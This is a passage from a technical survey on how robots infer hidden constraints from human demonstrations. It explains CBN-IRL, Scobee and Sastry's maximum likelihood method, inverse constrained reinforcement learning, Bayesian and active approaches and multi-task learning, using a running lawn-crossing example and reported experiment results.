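Constraints also make the computation harder. Michini and How could compute the action values for each candidate subgoal in advance. In CBN-IRL, the values also depend on f̂ᵢ, which changes whenever a step moves between segments. Park and colleagues therefore divide each feature's observed range into a fixed set of possible averages, compute the action values for those beforehand, and look up the nearest match during sampling.

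The method also reduces the number of possible combinations of constraints. With five features, 32 subsets could be active in a segment. The method first discards features that never stay consistent over any stretch of the demonstration, then treats each segment as having either all the remaining constraints or none of them.

### From samples to a moving arm

The clamp's position and direction take five numbers to describe, too many for a regular grid, so Park and colleagues sample states at random around a rough guidance path and connect neighbouring ones into a network. They keep some states in which the clamp touches the pipe, because a robot whose map contained no collisions could never learn that collisions are forbidden. An algorithm then finds a short route through the network that stays close to the demonstration, and the method learns from this route.

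To act in a new setting, the robot plans one segment at a time. A trajectory optimiser, a program that adjusts a whole path until it is as good as possible, minimises

Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖²

subject to starting at the current state, ending at the subgoal and keeping every constrained feature within ζ of its average. This favours short, smooth movements. The constraints carry over to a new pipe because the robot measures the features relative to whichever pipe is in front of it.

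### Passages, pipes and a screwdriver

The first test simulated a walk around a semicircular obstacle at a steady distance. When CBN-IRL and the subgoal method each used two subgoals, only CBN-IRL reproduced the curve. The subgoal method came closer with more subgoals, as one would expect when a method is tracing a curve it has already seen.

Park and colleagues then trained both methods on one winding passage and tested them on 1,000 others, whose walls followed sine curves of random height, frequency and starting point. They compared each path with a reference path using dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between paths and ignores differences in speed. CBN-IRL stayed closer to the reference on average, whether η was 0.01 or 10. The subgoal method inferred 2 subgoals at the lower setting and 16 at the higher one, and did better with 16.

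This test suited CBN-IRL unusually well because the reference path kept a set position between two walls, and one of the seven features was the ratio of the distances to those walls. A method that holds that ratio near its average will follow the reference path almost by definition.

In the clamp task, each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe. It then had to pass the clamp along four kinds of pipe, with 100 random starting poses for each kind. The table shows the number of successes out of 100.

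| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only (3 or 17 subgoals) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBN-IRL, 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| CBN-IRL, 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

Going from 3 subgoals to 17 didn't help the subgoal method with a single bent pipe, because subgoals learned along a straight line contain no information about how to get round a corner. The two reward-based methods coped with a gentle bend but not with sharper ones. Park and colleagues don't analyse these failures, but one possible reason is that a reward penalises misalignment without ruling it out, and the arm saves more distance by cutting the corner when the bend is sharper.

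The differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the hundred trials on each pipe varied only the starting pose, so the evidence for generalising to new shapes comes from three new pipes. The experiments also didn't test a hand-written alignment constraint, so they don't show how much of the success came from inferring the constraint rather than from having hard constraints at all.

Finally, Park and colleagues ran the method on a real arm. The arm located the pipe using a depth camera and a known model of the pipe. After one simulated demonstration on a straight pipe, it passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends, applying the constraints only after it reached the entrance. In a second task, it learned from a simpler pegboard to put a screwdriver into a hole. It first moved to a subgoal above the board, then held the screwdriver's angle steady while inserting it. Park and colleagues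 report that both tasks succeeded but do not give the number of trials.

### How much the robot worked out for itself

For the pipe task, the researchers supplied five features: progress along the pipe, distance from it, distance from its centreline, angle relative to it, and whether the clamp was touching it. Keeping the last three near zero nearly solves the task, so the robot only had to learn which features to hold steady and when to start.

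That is still useful, especially the "when". In the walk round the semicircle, the competing IRL methods did much worse with the same features, so a good list of features isn't enough by itself. But the list helped both by supplying useful measurements and by leaving out misleading ones.

On a straight pipe, a clamp that stays lined up with the pipe also keeps the same compass direction. If compass direction had been on the list, it would have been just as consistent as the angle to the pipe. Because a segment has either all its consistent constraints or none, the robot would have had to accept both, and it could not have satisfied both at the first bend. Park and colleagues avoided this by using only features that don't depend on a coordinate system. That was a sensible choice, but the robot could not have learned it from one demonstration on a straight pipe.

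The tolerance raises a similar problem. Park and colleagues set ζ by trial and error to make the results resemble the demonstration, and loosened it in the two-dimensional tests because the network of states was coarse. A small ζ turns the demonstrator's habits into strict rules, and a large one allows things the demonstrator would never do. The demonstration doesn't directly show where the limit is, because the demonstrator never went near it on purpose.

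### Constraints as typical behaviour

In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, Willibald and Lee (2025) present a more recent method that removes the all-or-none restriction. They point out that giving each feature its own limits makes the number of planning problems in CBN-IRL grow exponentially with the number of features. With ten possible settings for each of five features, every subgoal would need 100,000 sets of action values. They also note that CBN-IRL can restrict where the robot's hand goes and how it is turned, but not how hard it pushes, because its constraints work by removing transitions between positions.

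Their solution keeps the constraints out of the planning problem. Each segment has a subgoal and a Gaussian distribution over the features, and the probability of an observed step is the product of two terms. One measures how well the step serves the subgoal, and the other measures how typical its features are of the segment. The Gaussian has a separate spread for each feature, so nobody has to choose a common tolerance. It can also represent relationships between features, such as the force from a spring rising as the robot compresses it.

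To judge how well a step serves a subgoal, Willibald and Lee divide the value of the demonstrator's path from that step to the subgoal by the value of the best possible path. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the subgoal and every move goes as intended, this ratio is γ raised to the number of wasted steps. In the lawn example, if each unit of cost is one step, the person takes six steps to the door when four would do. With γ = 0.9, the door therefore scores 0.9² = 0.81 as the subgoal at the start of the walk, while the corner scores 1.

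The method's action values don't depend on the constraints it infers, so a ban on walking on grass can't make the detour look sensible. The method may still treat the whole walk as one segment if the features are similar on both sides of the lawn. But its constraints only describe what usually happens during a segment, whereas in CBN-IRL they help explain why the demonstrator chose one route over another.

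In a simulated task where a robot pushes a box off a table, Willibald and Lee's method put 89% of the recorded moments in the right segment, compared with 42% using subgoals alone and 80% clustering by features alone. Averaged over five measures, however, it beat feature clustering by only 79.2 to 77.3. With three demonstrations of a delicate box-gripping task on a real robot, their method scored 75%, against 62% and 56% for two other segmentation methods. They did not test CBN-IRL, so we don't yet know whether their method finds better constraints than CBN-IRL does.

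Knowing what behaviour is typical helps a robot detect problems. The robot learned what forces to expect in each position and stopped when the measured forces differed too much. In a small set of test runs, it caught every disturbance, including a person pushing the arm and a jammed gripper, with no false alarms. If it doesn't recognise a problem, it asks for a demonstration of how to recover.

### Constraints that bend the path

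Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, keep the link between constraints and choices. They work from video, tracking a few points on each object. Their idea resembles a string pulled tight around a post, which bends only where it touches the post. If a demonstrator prefers short movements and the path bends, some constraint must be pressing on it at the bend. Leaving aside the physics of the motion, the conditions are

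∇J + Σ λₖ∇gₖ = 0, with λₖ ≥ 0 and λₖgₖ = 0

where J is the cost of the path, gₖ ≤ 0 is the k-th constraint and λₖ measures how hard that constraint presses. The last condition says that a constraint can press only where the path is right at its limit. The algorithm searches for limits that come as close as possible to satisfying these equations. It can therefore learn a one-sided rule such as a minimum distance, and it drops candidate constraints that never affect the path.

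The method can also find the limits and the boundaries between stages together. In a simulated knot-tying task, it recovered both boundaries and both distance limits close to their true values in 2.3 seconds, though the researchers had specified which distances might matter in each stage. When they gave the algorithm three possible sequences of stages, it chose the right one, but that sequence's error was less than 1% lower than the runner-up's, so a little noise could have reversed the choice.

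In another test, a simulated car had to get past an obstacle. Qiu and colleagues' method avoided it in all 1,000 trials, while a method that learned only a cost function did so in 7%. Like the results with bent pipes, this suggests that hard constraints represent some tasks better, at least when someone has already specified the constraints' form.

The string analogy also shows that this approach misses rules that don't change the shortest path. On a straight pipe, a clamp that starts centred and aligned will stay that way on the shortest path whether or not a rule requires it, so the algorithm can't detect the rule from the demonstration. CBN-IRL can detect it because it looks for features that stay steady, but for the same reason it can mistake coincidences for rules.

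### Telling rules from coincidences

Prior knowledge of a task can help identify coincidences in a demonstration. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) addresses coincidences of timing in recordings of two-armed robots. One arm may happen to start moving just as the other finishes, and a robot that copies the recording may learn this timing as if the task required it. In this method, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, writes a program that divides the recording into segments and lists which relations between the arms the task requires. The robot can then practise with other timings, while segments that depend on one another keep their recorded offsets.

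*Pixel Code Policy* (2026), which turns demonstrations into programs for controlling a robot, includes an instruction to separate necessary requirements from "incidental patterns and uncertain hypotheses". It also advises against turning approximate constraints into strict checks that run while the robot is operating. Both methods reduce the need for a researcher to choose exactly the right features for each task. But the judgement about what is necessary still comes largely from outside the demonstration, and will be least reliable where a person's rule is unusual.

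The other way is to collect more evidence. Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, note that a hand moving in a straight line may be following a rail, as with a drawer, or sliding across a flat surface where it could have gone in any direction. People who know a task well make this ambiguity worse because they touch as little as possible, which reveals less about what constrains their movement. Li and Brock's robot replays the demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through each movement that involves contact, and a blocked push indicates a rail.

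After one demonstration on an insertion puzzle, the robot solved that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all 30 trials. Four imitation-learning methods trained on 30 demonstrations never completed any of them. On a second door lock, the robot failed all 20 trials at first, succeeded in 15 of 20 after a person corrected it once, and succeeded in all 20 after a second correction. Unlike CBN-IRL, the method first divides the demonstration into segments, using forces and changes in speed, and assumes that the division is right.

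A robot can push on drawers and locks to learn their constraints because those constraints are physical. If it tried to cross a lawn, the grass wouldn't stop it, and it still wouldn't know whether the owner minds.

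## Finding hidden constraints when the goal is known

When a person walks around a lawn they could physically cross, their route is evidence of a constraint. If the observer already knows that the person wants to save time and effort, choosing a detour that takes 6 units of time and effort over a crossing that takes 4 suggests that something forbade crossing.

To argue this way, the observer needs a nominal model, which is the task as they understand it before adding hidden constraints. It includes the reward function, so the observer has to infer only the constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry describe two kinds. A generic model might cover all cars on all roads, with speeds up to 500 km/h and a driver who wants to arrive soon. A baseline model comes from applying ordinary IRL to people's behavior before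 the constraint appeared.

### Cheaper routes not taken

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay turn the idea into a logical argument. Suppose a demonstration is the best possible within the rules. Any better route that satisfies all the known constraints must then break an unknown one, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. One safe demonstration therefore reveals many unsafe routes without anyone having to travel them.

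The algorithm samples cheaper routes by starting from one of them and repeatedly changing it in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps it cheaper than the demonstration. It also divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a label O(z), which is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The labels have to satisfy

Σ O(z) = 0, over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1, over the cells of each cheaper route

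The second condition is weak. A walk across the lawn might touch a dozen squares, and the condition only implies that at least one of them is forbidden. The algorithm learns more by changing only one point of the demonstration. If cutting a corner by one square would have saved effort, that square must be forbidden.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay illustrate the gain on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstration, about 33.6 million maps of safe and unsafe squares are possible. The table shows how many remain.

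| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the squares walked on | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three maps differ over two squares, at least one of which must be unsafe. No task on this grid has a better route that passes through only one of them, so further demonstrations can't show which map is correct.

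Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the demonstrator moves at most a distance Δ per step, an observer can be certain only about forbidden states within Δ of the edge of the forbidden area. To identify one state as the reason a route is unsafe, the observer must know that the states just before and after it are safe, so that state is at most one step from safe ground. If a large lawn were forbidden, the observer could be sure about the outermost strip of grass but never about the middle. Long straight edges are even harder to learn when the demonstrator is minimizing distance, because a straight path along the edge is already as short as possible.

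Features can overcome this limitation. In a test with a simulated robot on hilly ground, the algorithm recovered a hidden limit on slope exactly from one demonstration. If "grass" is a single feature, evidence that one strip is off limits counts against the whole lawn. This generalization helps if the rule is about grass, but it is wrong if the rule only protects a flower bed at the edge.

The logic also requires an optimal demonstrator, but real people sometimes overlook a shorter route. When people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its objective value (lower is better) was less than 90% of the value for the person's own route. Between 90% and 100%, they reduced the probability that the route was unsafe steadily to zero. The resulting map of the obstacle had larger errors than in any of their other experiments.

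### The constraint that removes the most

Scobee and Sastry replace the all-or-nothing logic with probabilities. They use the maximum entropy model of whole routes τ, and a constraint C deletes every route that contains a forbidden state-action pair. For N independent demonstrations D, none of which breaks C, the likelihood is

P(D|C) = Π exp(β R(τ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

where the product is over the demonstrations and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R(τ)) over all the routes that C permits. If any demonstration does break C, the likelihood is zero.

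The numerator is the same for every C, so only Z(C) matters. Let m be the share of the nominal model's probability that falls on routes C would delete. Then Z(C) is 1 − m times what it was without constraints, and

P(D|C) / P(D|no constraint) = 1 / (1 − m)ᴺ

The most likely constraint is therefore the one that forbids the behavior with the most total probability under the nominal model, without forbidding any demonstration.

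In the lawn example with β = 1, the nominal model gives walking round a probability of

exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.119

A ban on crossing reduces the probability of crossing from 0.881 to 0 and raises the probability of walking round to 1. Each detour therefore favours the ban by 8.39 to 1, and five detours favour it by 8.39⁵, or about 41,500 to 1. An observer who initially thought that one lawn in a hundred was off limits should now put the odds of a ban at about 420 to 1.

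The figure of 41,500 to 1 depends heavily on the assumptions. At β = 0.5 it would be about 710 to 1, and at β = 3 more than ten trillion to 1, because someone who rarely makes mistakes is much less likely to take a detour without a reason. If the grass is so soft that crossing costs 7 units, walking round is the better choice even without a ban, and five detours favour a ban by less than 5 to 1. If the person decided on the first day and has repeated the walk without thinking since, the five detours count as one decision, which favours a ban by 8.39 to 1.

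The comparison is also only between a ban and no ban. A strong dislike of grass would predict the detours almost as well.

### Forbidding everything nobody did

Forbidding a state-action pair that no demonstrator used never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations. An algorithm that may forbid any set of pairs can therefore always maximize the likelihood by forbidding every pair that doesn't appear in them. After five walks along the same edge of the lawn, it would forbid the grass, the back garden, standing still and stepping sideways on the path.

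Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to prevent this. An expert could supply a short list of plausible constraints, but this requires knowledge the observer may lack. The algorithm could penalize larger sets, but it would then have to compare a number of combinations that grows exponentially. They choose the third option, which is to build the set from minimal constraints that each forbid a single state, action or feature.

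The algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best single addition each round and never revises earlier ones. In each round, it computes the share of routes under the current model that would use each candidate at least once. It skips any candidate that appears in a demonstration and adds the remaining one with the largest share. It then recalculates the routes before the next round, since forbidding the lawn changes where people would walk.

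Choosing the best combination of i constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is too slow to solve exactly in general. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds the greedy choice has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. This is 100% after one round, 75% after two and about 70% after three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee concerns how much probability the constraints remove, so it doesn't imply that they are the true ones.

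The algorithm stops when another constraint would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. Scobee and Sastry measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and require an improvement of more than 0.1. Because no permitted constraint excludes a demonstration, the improvement equals −ln(1 − m), where m is now the share of the current model's probability that the new constraint would remove. The algorithm therefore adds a constraint only if it removes at least 9.5% of that probability.

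Suppose the person could also go through the back garden, at a cost of 12. Forbidding the lawn improves the fit by about 2.1, so the algorithm adds that ban. Forbidding the back garden as well would improve it by about 0.0025, so the algorithm stops there.

This rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry intended this, but it causes problems when there are very few demonstrations or very many. With a single demonstration, the algorithm will accept a ban that removes 10% of the expected routes, although the likelihood ratio in favour of the ban is only 1.1 to 1. With a thousand, it will reject a ban on a route that 5% of people were expected to take and nobody did, even though the ratio is then more than 10²² to 1.

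### A grid and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. A simulated agent had to go from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions and keeping its route short. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified hidden constraints of all three types: a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and a forbidden state.

The method missed one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is unsurprising. More demonstrations of the same task wouldn't help, because the stopping rule depends only on how much probability the ban removes, which is tiny.

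False constraints were less common with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints closely reproduced the observed routes even though many were false, so a close fit to the data is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on a floor that Scobee and Sastry had divided into one-foot squares. The researchers learned the nominal reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these were enough to make walking through the others unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, probably along with more false squares.

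The model behind these results assumes that each action has a known outcome. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, where nobody can be sure of staying out of a given state. They treat a state constraint as a limit on the chance of ending up in that state, which they set at 25%. On a simulated grid, the first five constraints the algorithm chose were true. The sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, where the model predicted some visits but the demonstrations happened to include none.

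### Too many states to list

The greedy algorithm has to consider candidates one by one, which is impossible when the states are continuous, like a car's position and speed. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network. For each state-action pair it outputs a number ζ(s,a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted, and the score ζ(τ) of a whole route is the product of the scores of its steps. Training follows the gradient of the same likelihood:

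(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the learner's own routes)

where ∇ means the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the quantity after it. Each update thus raises the scores of steps the demonstrators take and lowers those of steps the learner takes. Where both take the same steps, the two effects cancel.

In their illustration, two bridges lead to the goal. The lower one is quicker, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so a learner trained there takes the lower bridge. The update lowers that bridge's score because only the learner uses it. The learner then trains again under the new constraint, and the two steps alternate until its routes match the expert's. The learner learns to avoid the lower bridge without learning about the lion.

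Retraining the learner after every update to the constraints would be very slow. Malik, Anwar and colleagues reuse its old routes for several updates, weighting each step by how much its score has changed, and retrain once those routes differ too much from what the learner would now do. Their method requires a simulator but not its transition probabilities. They also report that the learned constraints carry over to simulated agents with different bodies or rewards, and such transfer is the main advantage of keeping rules separate from goals.

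The forbid-everything problem remains in another form, because a network flexible enough to score every pair separately could still forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations. Malik, Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards scores close to 1. But both this term and the gradient act only on routes that the demonstrators or the learner take. Elsewhere, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

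### How sure to be

Chou, Berenson and Ozay's method can separate the squares that must be forbidden from those that might be. The greedy algorithm and the neural network each return a single estimate of the constraints, which doesn't show how sure the observer should be of each part. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, instead infers a probability distribution over constraints. In the lawn example, suppose the observer starts by giving the lawn and the back garden each a 1% chance of being off limits. After five walks along the edge, the probability is 99.8% for the lawn and still about 1% for the back garden. The greedy algorithm would have listed the back garden as permitted, although the observer has learned nothing about it.

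There are usually too many possible constraint sets to check each one, so the computation relies on random sampling. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) describe one version in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. At each step, the algorithm picks a feature at random and either switches it between "constraint" and "not a constraint" or slightly changes the penalty for violating it. The algorithm then compares the likelihood before and after the change to decide whether to keep it.

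Papadimitriou and colleagues also say that the method can learn from fragments of a trajectory or even unconnected state-action pairs, that it works with imperfect demonstrators, and that the learner can use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask next. A longer version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reduces the computation by inferring constraints in separate regions and combining them.

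### People who sometimes break the rule

Suppose it is pouring on the sixth day and the person runs straight across the grass. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, the likelihood of the ban drops to zero, no matter how many detours came before. They acknowledge this weakness, which matters because people do break rules they believe in.

Replacing the ban with a penalty avoids this problem. If crossing adds a penalty of w units, the probability of walking round becomes 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)). Five detours and one crossing are most likely when this equals 5/6, which gives w = 3.6. These six walks are then about 3,200 times as likely as with no penalty. However, the model now treats crossing the lawn as discouraged rather than forbidden.

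The six walks are also consistent with a budget, meaning a rule that permits one crossing in six. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* describes a method for learning rules like this, which the demonstrator follows on average over many episodes. The method adjusts the cost function until an agent that stays within the budget behaves as the demonstrator did.

The learner can also ask people which demonstrations are better. Papadimitriou and Brown's method learns from such comparisons, so a demonstration that breaks a rule is useful evidence once someone ranks it below one that follows the rule. But this requires a person who knows the rule and is willing to judge, whereas learning from behaviour was appealing because nobody had to explain anything.

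### A test in motorway traffic

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on the same tasks. They built one task from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which they cut into 3,041 scenes. In each scene, the learner drives one car while the other cars follow the paths that human drivers took.

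Liu and colleagues took the demonstrations from an artificial driver, which they trained to stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or to keep at least 20 metres from other cars. Demonstrations from human drivers would have provided no right answer to score against, because nobody knows exactly which constraints they keep. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can recover a known rule in realistic traffic, and provides no evidence about the rules human drivers follow.

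The table gives the share of test trips on which each learner broke the true rule, and the average reward it collected before doing so.

| Method | Too fast | Reward | Too close | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint as a penalty in the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier separating expert from learner | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy with a neural network | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
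| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The first method broke the rules least, but its rewards were so low that it had hardly learned to drive. The last, which Liu and colleagues introduced, estimates a distribution for each state-action pair and makes the learner satisfy constraints drawn from it, which encourages caution. It did best overall but still broke a very simple rule on roughly a quarter to a third of its trips. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method that, at a confidence setting of 70%, had fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on the same task.

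Liu and colleagues also gave the methods demonstrations that broke the constraints. They used a simulated running robot that had to stay out of part of its track, and added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learners violated the constraint more often as that share rose. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

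### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating methods require the learner to cross the lower bridge, at least in a simulator, to discover that it is off limits. Where no good simulator exists, someone has to supply recordings of behaviour that may break the rules, and collecting those can be dangerous.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid both by returning to the idea of higher-reward routes. They first train a model of how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations. Then they take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the actions and use the model to predict the resulting route. They score each version by adding the reward over the stretch to an estimate of the reward still to come from the state where it ends. If the altered actions score higher than the original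 ones, the algorithm treats the predicted route as forbidden.

The estimate of later reward keeps the method from favoring a shortcut that saves two steps but leads into a dead end. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's route is the best one permitted, and the model and the estimate are exact, any altered stretch that scores higher must break the constraint at some step. In practice none of these conditions holds exactly. The proof also implies only that at least one step is a violation, but the training raises the average violation score of the whole imagined stretch, so it can wrongly mark permitted steps as violations. A second part of the training uses the optimality conditions for a path at the boundary of a constraint.

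They compared the method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs recordings that may include violations. In four simulated mazes, they divided the area shared by the inferred and true forbidden regions by the total area the two regions cover. The new method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced rule-breaking steps by 35% to 97%. For one four-legged robot, these steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000, while reward fell by about 10%. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded steps, all safe, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 that could include violations.

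When the form of the rule is known and only a number is missing, Zhang and colleagues can solve for that number from a single demonstration. For a simulated runner that had to stay on one side of a line at −3, the estimate was −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same line, it was −2.05. They link this larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. Every method that infers rules from the better options a demonstrator passed up has this weakness, because it attributes any failure to optimise to a rule.

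### Asking for the right demonstration

The ban on moving up and to the left stayed hidden because the agent had no reason to go that way. A single trip from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would have exposed it. A learner can ask for such a trip instead of waiting for one. This is called active constraint learning.

In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) have the learner choose where the next demonstration starts and ends. The learner represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and a degree of uncertainty at every point. It fits this distribution to the places where earlier demonstrations pressed against the constraint and the direction in which the constraint pushed back.

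The learner draws several plausible versions of the forbidden area from this distribution. For each version, it finds the point on the edge where it is least certain, then looks for a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted path between them should touch that point. If the forbidden area bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. That choice may not work if the edge curves inwards, so the learner also tries a pair along the line at right angles to the edge. It requests both demonstrations because the shape isn't known in advance. If the forbidden area were a lawn, the learner would request a walk between two points on opposite sides of a corner it hadn't yet tested.

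Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated wheeled robot and three complicated obstacles, the learner correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% with random choices. For a simulated drone, it classified 99.19% correctly, compared with 94.23% with random choices. The differences look small because most points are easy to classify. Random choices left many more errors near the edges of obstacles, where a robot following a short path will be. The method also produced a more accurate map of an obstacle with a real seven-jointed arm, though Qiu and colleagues give no percentages for that test.

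The places the learner chooses may be forbidden. In these experiments, they needed only a 55% probability of being safe, and some of the starting points needed only 30%. That does no harm in a simulation, but a person might reasonably object to starting from a forbidden place, such as the middle of a flower bed.

The demonstrator in the simulations was also an optimisation program, which minimised a cost function that the learner knew exactly. A person who agrees to walk from the gate to the pond may take the long way round for reasons the learner doesn't know.

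## Finding constraints when goals are unknown or differ between people

Suppose roses grow along the path round the lawn, and the person likes them enough to lower the cost of walking round by 3. Walking round now costs 3 and crossing costs 4, so they would walk round even without a ban. An observer who doesn't know about the roses still thinks walking round costs 6 and crossing costs 4. With β = 1, five detours then favour a ban by about 41,500 to 1, as before, and ten by 1.7 billion to 1. With the right costs, ten detours would favour a ban by only 23 to 1.

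An observer who assumes the wrong reward can infer a constraint that doesn't exist, because the constraint is the only part of the model that can change. More evidence then makes the observer more confident in that constraint. Demonstrators who choose badly cause the same problem. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, assume that an expert follows a known controller and departs from it only to stay safe. If the expert departs from it for any other reason, their algorithm can mark safe places that the controller would have visited as forbidden.

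The assumption of a known reward is still common. Zhang and colleagues make it in the main version of their October 2026 method.

### Many tasks with one rule

People with different goals often keep the same rules. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, which introduced the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks, gives the example of a road accident that every car must avoid, wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses differences in goals to find the shared rule. It assumes that the observer knows the reward for each task, so its method does not handle unknown goals.

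The method is a game between two players, both of them parts of the algorithm. Write J(π,r) for the total reward that policy π can expect, J(π,c) for its expected total cost, and π_E for the experts' policy. With a single task, each round has two steps:

1. The policy player finds the π with the highest J(π,r), subject to J(π,c) ≤ J(π_E,c).
2. The constraint player picks the cost function c with the highest J(π,c) − J(π_E,c), added up over all the policies found so far.

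A small extra term in the second step keeps c from changing too much between rounds. The rounds work much as they do in the two-bridges example. In the lawn example without the roses, the policy first crosses the grass, then the constraint player puts a cost on the grass, and the policy goes around it.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the constraints found will produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the experts and violates the true constraint only slightly more than they do. This guarantee only covers behaviour on the same task, and the constraint can still be wrong in places the experts never visited.

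The learned constraint is often too strict about the back garden. Learning algorithms usually keep some randomness in their policies, so the policy occasionally enters the garden. The constraint player gains by forbidding that too, which is another case of the forbid-everything problem.

Observing other people's errands corrects this. Suppose someone else fetches tools from a shed in the back garden, and a third person hangs out washing there. In the multi-task version, the constraint player can choose only constraints that the experts satisfy on every task, so it cannot ban the back garden. It can still ban the lawn if none of the experts steps on it, and the evidence for that ban grows with each errand on which crossing the lawn would have been quicker.

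Kim and colleagues tested this on a maze with ten tasks, each with a different route from the left side to the right. A simulated four-legged robot, which could walk through the walls, had to learn where they were from experts' routes. When it learned from only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and then combining their outputs also failed, probably because a corridor that only one task uses looks like a wall in the other nine. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

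Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more tasks. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 3,600 on Michini and How's grid, with its 400 squares and nine actions. Each policy must reach the constraint's limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, that the learned constraint works well on average over new tasks of the same kind. This offers little protection on an unusual task, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks.

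Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of the method finds both the failures themselves and every state from which nobody could be sure of avoiding them. If the failure is hitting a wall, the constraint also covers driving towards the wall too fast to stop. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states, so a constraint learned from one car may be too strict for another.

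### Why a shared penalty isn't enough

The simpler method of running ordinary IRL on all the demonstrations and treating whatever they have in common as a penalty can fail even with only one state and two actions. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*.

A parent has two children and one front seat, and neither child may have the seat more than half the time. In a model without memory, the only policy that keeps this rule is to toss a fair coin each time. A reward function makes the coin toss optimal only if it gives both choices the same reward. But then always choosing the older child is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

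Adding a shared penalty to known rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the parent has no preference between the children on the school run but would rather have the older child on long trips, because that child can read a map. To make the coin toss optimal, the penalty would have to be the same for both children on the school run and higher for the older child on long trips. Kim and colleagues avoid this by scaling their learned constraint separately for each task.

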